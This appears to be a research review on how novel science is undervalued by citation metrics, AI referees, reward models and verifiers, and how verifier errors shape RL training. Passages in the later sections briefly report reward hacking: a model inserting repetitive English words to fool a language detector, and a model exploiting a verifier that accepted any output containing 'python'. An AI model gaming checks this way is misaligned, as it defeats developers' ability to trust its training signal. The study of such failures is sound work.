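One example is a 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary about how a small group split after a conflict. It attracted almost no notice for about 30 years. Then two network scientists, Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, used its record of the group's friendships to test a program for finding communities in networks, and others adopted the data as a standard test. The paper became important because its data happened to suit a problem in another field, so anthropologists did not misjudge it by failing to foresee this.

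Other papers could have been recognised sooner if the right readers had seen them. Glänzel and Garfield list a 1980 mathematical model of how proteins stick to surfaces, which appeared in a biology journal and later drew most of its attention from physicists. A physicist who had seen it in 1980 might have recognised its use immediately.

Miura and colleagues reach a different conclusion about where rediscovery begins. They identified each sleeping beauty's "prince", the paper published within five years of the awakening that later authors most often cited alongside it. Among high-impact pairs, the two papers were more likely to be in the same field. The two studies could both be right, since Ke and colleagues counted all of a paper's citations and sorted fields by journal. A specialist may revive an old paper that people outside the field then use much more widely.

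### Papers that never reached their readers

Some papers are recognized late because they appeared "somewhere obscure", as Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* puts it. Glänzel and Garfield mention a 1980 paper in German that introduced a spiral tube for keeping the urethra open. It had two citations by 1989 and more than a hundred by 2004. Urologists who did not read German had never seen the idea, so they had not judged it unimportant.

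Publication in obscure journals cannot explain every case of late recognition. When Ke and colleagues sorted the top 0.1% of papers for late recognition by subject, the category that includes the general journals Nature, Science and PNAS came third. The ranking doesn't adjust for how many papers each category publishes, but it shows that readers can ignore a paper for decades even if it appears in a famous journal.

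People can also use an idea for years while rarely citing the paper that proposed it. Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index became widely cited only around 2000, when researchers were debating how to use citation counts, but scholars had been using the index he built from it since at least 1970.

No study has sorted a random sample of sleeping beauties by cause, so nobody knows what share early readers misjudged. The famous cases suggest that papers with the longest delays often became important only after publication. Shorter delays leave less time for new technologies and fields to appear, so early readers may more often have missed importance that was already there.

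### Novel papers do badly in short citation counts

Studies of sleeping beauties start from papers that eventually succeeded. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang and colleagues instead started from novel papers and followed them whether or not they succeeded. They analysed about 660,000 papers from 2001 and counted citations for 15 years.

A paper counted as novel if its reference list paired two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair earned more points the less the two journals overlapped in which other journals were cited alongside them. A 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine pairs were new and together scored 6.89, enough to put the paper among the most novel 1% in its field. The paper identified a direct target of the drug in the body, which also suggested a possible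 cancer treatment.

About 89% of papers had no new pairs. Wang and colleagues compared the rest with these, adjusting for field, number of authors and references, and international collaboration:

| Compared with papers that made no new pair | Moderately novel | Highly novel (top 1% of field) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being among the 1% most cited after 15 years | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from the paper's own field | About 10% lower | No clear difference |
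| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
| First year when they were clearly more likely to be in the top 1% | Year 9 | Year 4 |
| Impact factor of the journal | About 10% lower | About 17% lower |

If 10 in 1,000 ordinary papers reach the most cited 1%, about 16 in 1,000 highly novel papers do. Highly novel papers were also more likely to be among the least cited 10%.

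In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. A committee that counts citations over two years, or an AI model trained to predict such counts, would therefore underrate the group of papers that later produces more of the most cited work. Journal impact factors have the same problem because they also use citations from the first two years.

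Wang and colleagues argue that low quality can't explain this pattern, since poor papers would not overtake the others later. They suggest that a paper's own field resists new approaches. But highly novel papers trailed ordinary papers in their own field only for the first seven years, and eventually did as well. People in the field may have needed time to learn how to use the work, or the work may have been mainly useful to other fields. Other fields also take longer to cite any paper, novel or not, than its own field does.

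Referees from a novel paper's own field may therefore miss much of its importance even if none of them is prejudiced.

Novel papers may have appeared in journals with lower impact factors because their authors submitted them there. This would be consistent with the finding by Teplitskiy and colleagues that journals favoured novel manuscripts, because that study compared manuscripts submitted to the same journal. Wang and colleagues could see only where papers were finally published. The choice of journal doesn't fully explain the slow recognition, because novel papers in high-impact journals also gained citations more slowly than other papers there.

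Unfamiliar combinations of concepts differ, and some expose gaps in knowledge. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, mapped which concepts appear together in 34 million papers. They looked for papers whose new connection closed a loop of concepts around an unexplored region. For example, a 1994 paper used DNA molecules to solve a mathematical puzzle about routes. It directly linked two topics that researchers had previously connected only through a chain of other topics. This closed the loop and drew attention to unstudied links among the topics in it.

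Fewer than 1% of papers opened such a gap. These papers received fewer citations than others in the first five years but more over twenty, and their odds of being among the 1% most cited were 57% higher than those of papers with no new combination. In the main analysis, papers that combined concepts for the first time without opening a gap had no such advantage. Slow recognition may therefore do the most harm when a new connection gives other researchers more to investigate.

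### Work that nobody rediscovered

All these studies can identify late recognition only if recognition eventually came. Ke and colleagues started with a database of 35 million papers and left out the nearly 13 million that had no citations. Including them would not have helped, because a paper without citations has no late peak for B to measure. In the medical data, more than 4 million papers stayed little cited for ten years. Most were probably of little importance, but the citation record cannot show which ones were important.

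Rediscovery can depend on luck. The most extreme case in van Raan's 2004 study was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that extends Einstein's account of gravity. It received no citations for ten years, then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague then remembered the old paper. Van Raan thinks it probably helped that Romans had written it at the same institute in Santa Barbara.

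If nobody had remembered Romans's paper, Polchinski's work would still have shown that the idea was important, but only Polchinski would have been cited for it, and Romans's paper would seem to have deserved its neglect. If colleagues remember only one such paper in ten, nine are lost for each known sleeping beauty. Nobody knows the real figure, and researchers cannot work it out from citation data. They would need to reread a random sample of forgotten papers and look for results that others later rediscovered.

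## How AI judges and reward models treat unfamiliar work

A language model could reread millions of forgotten papers far faster than people, but it would find the important ones only if its scores reflected merits that people had missed. Developers already use AI to evaluate other AI systems' answers, and some referees use it to review papers. Some of these evaluators are reward models, which learn to score work from past judgments. Others are general language models that follow written instructions.

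### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the formula gives to the answer the raters chose.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains an important insight. Raters who notice it choose that answer 95% of the time, and the rest choose at random. If everyone notices, the difference in score that best fits their choices is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If only one rater in ten notices, the better answer wins 54.5% of its comparisons and the difference shrinks to 0.18.

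Now suppose the other nine raters find the insight odd and choose the answer containing it only 40% of the time. That answer then wins 45.5% of its comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.18 below the answer without the insight. More comparisons from the same kind of raters would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

### Measuring the preference for familiar text

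A general liking for familiar text enters the scores in the same way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. They relate it to findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and trust text that is easy to read. They write the reward for an answer y to a question x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model (a language model before any preference training) would produce that answer. Base models learn to predict huge amounts of text, so this probability is a reasonable measure of how typical an answer is. The weight α is the strength of the bias. The noise ε(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when raters compare two answers.

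To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's probability under two base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time.

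However, α may partly reflect real merit. Among equally correct answers, the more typical ones may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to call them more helpful.

*Verbalized Sampling* also checks four preference datasets using five base models. In 52% to 62% of pairs, raters had preferred the answer to which the base model assigned a higher probability. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not match the answers on correctness and good answers may be more probable. GPT-4 provided the preferences in one of the datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

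### How much better a rare answer has to be

Developers usually train a language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The best possible model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the biased reward turns the typicality term into an extra power of π_ref:

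π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and α equals β, so γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.94 and 0.06, so the rarer answer loses more than two thirds of its share.

The two answers are equal only if the rare one's true quality is higher by βγ ln(0.8/0.2), which is 2.77β in this example. If β is 1, an unbiased rater would prefer an answer that much better 16 times out of 17.

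| Exponent γ | Common answer | Rare answer | Extra quality the rare answer needs to keep its 20% | Extra quality it needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.39β |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.39β | 2.77β |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 2.77β | 4.16β |

Only part of this handicap comes from the raters. Even without typicality bias, the rare answer would need an advantage of 1.39β to become as likely as the common one, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model.

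The algebra is correct, but the measured α has to be converted before it can be used in the formula. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 are based on the average per token (a word or part of a word). For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 for the whole answer. If β were 0.1, γ would be about 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

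The bias can still have a large effect. In the HelpSteer data, being one standard deviation more typical raised an answer's reward by about 0.35. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of producing that answer rather than an equally good but less typical one by about 33.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on example answers can make a model's outputs too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data. But it cites evidence that training on preferences reduces variety, and notes that collecting more preference data does not remove the cause.

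Typicality bias also concerns wording at least as much as ideas. A language model may assign a fairly high probability to a startling idea if it is written in plain sentences. The bias therefore lowers the scores of important work only if that work also reads unusually, and the HelpSteer ratings do not show how often important work does.

### Do AI judges prefer familiar text too?

Language models that grade text show a similar preference for typical text. Researchers measure how typical a text is to a model by its perplexity, exp(−average log-probability per token), which is lower for more typical text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than human experts did. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of high-perplexity documents, while the experts' ratings showed no such pattern. *Self-Preference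 Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that AI judges gave higher ratings to low-perplexity text whether or not they had written it. It suggests that high-perplexity text may come from subjects the judges do not fully understand.

Both studies link this preference to AI judges' tendency to favour their own outputs, but later work found that tendency to be smaller than it had seemed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. Familiarity does not fully explain self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own answers to programming tasks when the comparison included only the most predictable outputs. Unfamiliar text is presumably harder to judge, so uncertainty may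 also explain some of the apparent bias against it.

### Scoring a solution without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They removed the question, removed part of the solution or paired the solution with the wrong question. Then they checked how well the reward model could still pick the best of several solutions. These are average percentages of problems solved on four sets of problems, with solutions from a stronger and a weaker language model:

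| What the reward model received | Stronger model, best of 16 | Weaker model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Full solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues somewhat overstate their conclusion that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and complete, and depend little on understanding the problem. For the weaker model, selection had gained 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced the gain by 3.0 points, about as much as removing half the solution. A solution also tends to repeat the numbers and terms in the question, so the reward model may not need to see the question separately. Supplying the wrong question eliminated the whole gain, so the reward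 model did use the question when it had one.

The experiment suggests that if much of the score depends on whether the steps look complete, a correct solution that takes a short, unusual route may score lower than a longer, standard one. Importance is even harder than correctness to detect from a solution's form, because it depends on problems outside the work.

A judge can also reach the right verdict without noticing the merits that justify it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split experts' explanations for their preferences into separate reasons, then had 19 language models give reasons for their own verdicts. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, were right about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the reasons. In one case, o3-mini correctly preferred one set of advertisements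 but cited its layout and emoji, while the experts' reasons included that the other set left out the product's name and broke the length limit.

A judge that relies on such signs will probably do worse on important work that lacks them. But the 40% figure may make the models look worse than they are, because a model gets no credit for a good reason the experts missed.

### Correct answers that judges mark wrong

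The knowledge ceiling is easiest to test on problems with known answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judges accepted correct solutions less often as the problems got harder, but their success at rejecting wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty.

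In some of these rejections, the judge works through the problem, makes an error and rejects a correct solution because it doesn't match the judge's own answer, much like the earlier example of a judge whose answer key contains mistakes. On hard problems, about 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such an error. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges too, but on the hardest problems a stronger judge sometimes helped little. Fourteen of the models were fairly small and the other was GPT-4o, so current models should reach their limits on harder problems than these.

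*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This supports the idea that checking is easier than solving, but the standard is low, because a model that accepted every step without reading it would make the two shares equal.

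Judges also reject correct work for reasons unrelated to a lack of knowledge:

- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge rejected 15% of the legal answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required.
- *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes valid proofs that scored close to zero because they came after a failed first attempt. Human graders marked only the final argument.
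- *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges who rely only on reference answers give low scores to correct answers missing from the references. Averaging several such judges does not help, because they share the error.

AI judges are also often too generous. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), they gave students' flawed mathematics too many marks when the approach looked plausible, sometimes after identifying the key error. All these results concern correctness, and a judge that recognises every correct answer could still rank the important ones below the rest.

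### Language models as referees

Papers have no answer key, so studies of AI referees usually compare them with human ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Most models gave higher ratings than people did. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rated one year's NeurIPS papers an average of 2.4 points higher than people did, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated the ICLR papers about half a point lower. Nearly all the models criticised unclear writing less often than people did, and several criticised poor reproducibility more often.

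AI reviewers may mention a paper's merits but give them little weight in the verdict. Li and Xiao (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, counted the concepts in reviews of 1,683 papers. GPT-4o included about 16% more concepts than human referees when listing the strengths of good ICLR papers. But its reviews changed little with the quality of the paper. One measure of their content rose by 5.7% from good papers to weak ones, compared with 50% for human reviews.

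*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs that found a similar weakness. Ratings in reviews written entirely by AI fell in a narrow range and did not separate good papers from bad ones well. A narrow range undervalues the best papers even when the referee has no objection to them. If a referee gives every paper a 7 or an 8, an outstanding paper can score at most one point higher than a poor one.

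### Judging novelty

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough*", built a system specifically to assess novelty. It extracts a paper's claims, searches for related work, ranks what it finds and compares the claims with the 20 closest papers. They tested it on 182 ICLR submissions whose human reviews discussed novelty. A shift in the table is a conclusion about novelty that is clearly more or less favourable than the human reviewer's:

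| Evaluator | Same conclusion as the human reviewer | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Afzal and colleagues' system | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Scideator | 22.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |

The systems err in different directions, so a general bias against novel papers can't explain the table. If we treat the first human reviewer as correct, the best system was less likely than a second human reviewer to give a paper too little credit for novelty. Its lead over people is doubtful, though, because the researchers designed its instructions using the same 182 papers, and because one model, GPT-4.1, wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the human ones for comparison and judged whether they agreed.

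In a larger test, *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human assessments of novelty for 1,684 papers from a language-processing conference. They reached the less favourable conclusion that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. But the models were given only the statements about novelty in each paper's introduction, which is not enough to tell whether somebody else had the idea first.

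The benchmark's measure of correctness is also weak, because it compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments. If human referees praise a paper's method three times and criticise its data once, a model that praises the data three times and criticises the method once gets a perfect score.

Both studies use the human reviewers' judgments as the standard, so neither can detect novelty that the reviewers missed. An evaluator can also recognise that an idea is new without recognising that it is useful.

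### Few tests of importance

The clearest measured failure to judge importance still comes from Lu and colleagues' study of finance papers, in which GPT-4o's significance scores did not predict publication. Its overall scores did, and papers it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to reach a top journal, after adjustment for the authors' reputation. This predictive power came from its judgments of correctness and writing, while its judgments of originality, like those of significance, added nothing. Giving the model a referee guide that stressed importance did not help, and accounting papers showed the same pattern.

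Human referees don't seem much better at this task, since their impact ratings at NeurIPS correlated only weakly with later citations. The model's uninformative significance scores also aren't evidence that it marked down the most important papers.

There are some hints that AI reviewers undervalue outstanding work. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from three companies rated accepted conference papers higher than rejected ones. However, the OpenAI and Claude models gave comparatively low ratings to papers chosen for talks, the conference's highest category. The models used a narrower range of ratings than people did, which would produce this pattern even if they didn't undervalue outstanding work. According to the study, a conference's choice of talks is also an imperfect measure of scientific quality.

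*LLM-REVal* (2025) examined papers that AI referees repeatedly scored low in a simulation, even after revisions. Human referees had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted one. The study concludes that AI referees can systematically undervalue research that experts consider valuable. The evidence for this is weak, since 5 out of 10 is not a high score and only one of the papers was accepted.

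Careful human referees might not handle unusual work better than AI judges do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* notes that existing evidence does not establish that they favour exploratory research.

### What if the outcome is early citations?

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared AI referees' assessments of papers with what happened after publication. Nine open models rated papers from machine-learning conferences held between 2017 and 2023. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.15 at most, and were off by two to three points out of ten on average, mostly because they were too high. The errors were much smaller for papers that people rated highly, but a model that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the models recognise good papers.

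One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, nevertheless tracked citations better than the human referees did:

| Correlation of ratings with | Human referees | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Disruption | −0.09 | −0.21 |

A paper's disruption index is high when later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. The model therefore gave lower ratings to the papers that most changed what others cited, and this tendency was stronger than in people's ratings.

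An evaluator can be slightly better than another at predicting five-year citations and still undervalue novel papers more, because novel papers tend to gain citations slowly. It can predict early citations well by favouring clear papers on popular topics, and Akella and colleagues suggest that the models may be doing this. A developer who chose the model whose scores correlate best with five-year citations could therefore end up with one that underrates work whose importance takes longer to appear.

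The advantage may also be partly spurious. The papers were several years old when the models came out, so a model's training data could have included discussions of the famous ones. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model whose training data ended before the conferences they studied.

Akella and colleagues also tested whether ratings could pick out the most cited 1% of papers. In random pairs of one such paper and one other, gpt-oss-120b rated the top paper higher about 60% of the time, and human referees did so about 57% of the time. But they included heavily cited papers whether people had rated them high or low, and less cited papers only if people had rated them high. Leaving out the less cited papers that people correctly rated low makes human judgment look worse than it is.

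A better test would use a model trained only on text written before 2001 to score papers from 2001, then compare its scores with the papers' citation counts after two years and after fifteen. If the scores matched the early counts much better than the later ones, the model would be rewarding papers that become popular quickly.

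## What training does with correct outputs that are scored too low

A low score from an AI judge affects the paper being reviewed. If developers train a model on the judge's scores, a low score also makes the model less likely to produce similar outputs.

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several solutions, and a verifier scores each one 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The training program then works out how each solution compares with the rest of its group:

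advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions. Five are correct and conventional, and the verifier gives each of them 1. One is correct but uses an unfamiliar method, and the verifier gives it 0. The other two are wrong and also get 0. The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

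| Solutions | Score | Advantage | Advantage with perfect scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct and conventional | 1 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| One correct but unfamiliar | 0 | −1.29 | +0.58 |
| Two wrong | 0 | −1.29 | −1.73 |

When a correct but unfamiliar solution is scored too low, training suppresses it just as it suppresses errors. The low score also gives conventional solutions too much credit and wrong ones too small a penalty.

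If the unfamiliar solution is the only correct one of the eight, every solution scores 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Correct scoring would have given that solution an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. On the hardest questions, then, the verifier's mistake leaves the correct solution unrewarded rather than penalized.

### Errors on all correct work, or on one kind

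In this section, a false negative is correct work marked wrong, and a false positive is wrong work marked correct. If a verifier rejects 40% of correct solutions and passes 15% of wrong ones, correct solutions receive an average reward of 0.60 and wrong ones 0.15. Correct work receives a higher average reward whenever the false negative and false positive rates add up to less than 100%.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses this condition with a mathematical model of GRPO. It defines J as 1 minus the sum of the verifier's two error rates. When J is positive, wrong solutions gradually disappear, and the verifier's errors only slow this down. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. When J is negative, wrong solutions take over. The researchers then trained a small language model to write Python programs, with artificial errors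 added to the scores. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

This analysis assumes that the verifier is equally likely to miss any correct solution. Suppose instead that it misses 90% of the unfamiliar ones:

| Kind of solution | Share of all solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and conventional | 57% | 0.98 |
| Correct but unfamiliar | 3% | 0.10 |
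| Wrong | 40% | 0.15 |

Wrong solutions now receive more reward than unfamiliar correct ones. But a developer who checked only the overall error rates would see that the verifier rejects 6.4% of correct solutions and accepts 15% of wrong ones. These rates give a J of 0.79, which looks good, and overall accuracy would probably rise during training.

Unfamiliar correct solutions can become rarer in training even if they score higher than wrong ones, because training compares each solution with the group's average. Suppose the verifier accepts half of the unfamiliar correct solutions and no wrong ones, so the unfamiliar correct solutions score 0.5 on average. While the model is weak and the group's average is 0.3, these solutions tend to beat it and become more common. Once the group's average reaches 0.9, they tend to fall below it and become rarer. A model could therefore learn an unfamiliar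 method early in training and lose it later, even though neither the method nor the verifier has changed.

### Which correct answers do verifiers reject?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a popular rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The verifier most often rejected correct answers because they contained ordinary words, and next most often because of differences in formatting and notation, such as whether a range was written as an interval or as inequalities.

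That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the share of correct answers that verifiers rejected, which averaged 14% on four sets of mathematics problems. The rate was higher for stronger models and more varied questions, and one verifier rejected more than half of the correct answers on general science. The verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer.

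Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning. Four common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

These errors are concentrated on certain kinds of answer, which differ from others mostly in how they are written. A model can therefore switch to the notation a verifier expects without giving up an idea.

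Software tests come closer to penalising an unfamiliar route. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks that developers use to train models. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests accept or reject. The tests were written alongside one fix, and some check details that the description never mentions, such as the name of an internal function, so a different fix can solve the problem and still fail.

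The researchers counted a suspected fault only if an actual alternative fix followed the description but failed the tests. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a faulty test. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because AI models decided which alternatives were reasonable. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 suspect requirements and agreed that a programmer could not have inferred 33 of them.

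In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer could easily mistake the unsolved tasks for hard ones. When the researchers added the missing requirement to a task's description, the model solved it about two more times in eight attempts, on average. In one case, adding one sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

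Stricter tests can add to the problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes new tests designed to catch faulty fixes in 500 programming tasks. A manual check found that the new tests for 53 of the tasks required details specific to the reference fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests.

AI judges that work without an answer key also concentrate their errors on certain kinds of problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a result from Zhou and colleagues in which a judge rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If important work tends to come from hard problems, this pattern is more worrying than a verifier's mistakes over punctuation.

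### Does accuracy recover?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that let them choose the verifier's errors. In one test, the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but later in training.

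In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy recovered in both cases, after a longer delay.

This is strong evidence that false negatives don't necessarily stop a model from learning to give correct answers, even when they all affect one kind of output. But the models usually recovered by no longer producing the kind of output the verifier rejected. They lost nothing important, since a sum has the same answer in Chinese. If a verifier rejected a useful method, a model could likewise recover its accuracy by no longer using that method.

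The verifier would also seem to improve. In the English test, it at first rejected almost every correct answer. This rate fell quickly as the models adapted, although the verifier stayed the same. A developer who measured its errors only at the end of training would conclude that it was accurate.

A model can't always adapt. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects everything in one subject, the model gets no useful signal there and stops improving.

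Experiments with the errors that real verifiers make found modest but lasting losses:

- Xu and colleagues used a small language model to recheck every answer that the rule-based verifier rejected. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Most of the gain came from a test made up of answers that are hard to verify, and accuracy on one of the others fell slightly. The training questions were ones on which the verifier had already made mistakes, so the gain on ordinary questions may be smaller.
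- Huang and colleagues made a similar change and raised average accuracy on six tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Longer training with the original verifier did not close the gap.
- Zhang and colleagues compared training on audited programming tasks with training on the same number of original ones. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two separate tests.

In the third experiment, simply dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. Those tasks had done little damage, because a model learns nothing from a group of solutions that all score 0. The damage came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, because these rewarded correct fixes that happened to match the hidden details and penalised other correct fixes.

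Studies disagree about how much bad scores harm training, as the titles *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) show. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the disagreement by separating kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without reversals.

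Answer keys do more lasting harm when they contain the model's own typical mistakes, because training then rewards the model for repeating a mistake and penalises it for the right answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found measurable losses when only 20% to 30% of the answers in the key were wrong.

Developers still have good reason to prefer strict verifiers because a model can learn to exploit false positives. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted any output containing the word "python", one model's accuracy ended near zero, compared with 85.6% under perfect scoring. To avoid such a collapse, a developer may sensibly accept more false negatives. But this isn't a general rule, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cautions that its results do not show false positives to be inherently worse.

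### Methods that later evaluators never see

Rad and colleagues point out that if a model never produces a correct solution to a problem during this kind of training, the verifier's scoring cannot create one. A method that has become rare is also hard to recover. If a model uses it in 10% of its solutions, a group of eight solutions contains at least one example 57% of the time. At 1%, this falls to 8%, and at 0.1%, to 0.8%.

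If a developer then installs a better verifier, it will rarely have the neglected method to score, because the model now rarely produces it. Developers can return to an earlier copy of the model, but they have no obvious reason to if accuracy has risen and the lost method appears in none of the outputs they examine.

Training with an accurate verifier also narrows a model's range. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the usual training objective does not reward variety among correct solutions, so a model that always uses one correct method scores the same as a model that uses ten. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the correct method most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. A loss of variety is therefore not evidence that a verifier undervalued anything. But false negatives on rare methods add to this existing pressure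 against them, as does typicality bias in human ratings.

Researchers measure this narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Training often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the decline to training for too long, and finds that most updates in a standard run are excessive if the aim is to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can widen that range at all.

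*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that uses no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. The paper tracks individual problems as correct minority answers disappear.

On some problems in a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a small Llama model got worse during training or never succeeded. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never won. Once a wrong answer had a stable majority, the correct one rarely won again.

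Across three models and two sets of problems, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. Average accuracy still rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. The damage depended heavily on the model's ability. On the set of 500 problems, the strongest model got worse on only 0.8%, since its majority answers were usually right from the start.

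### Students that outperform their supervisors

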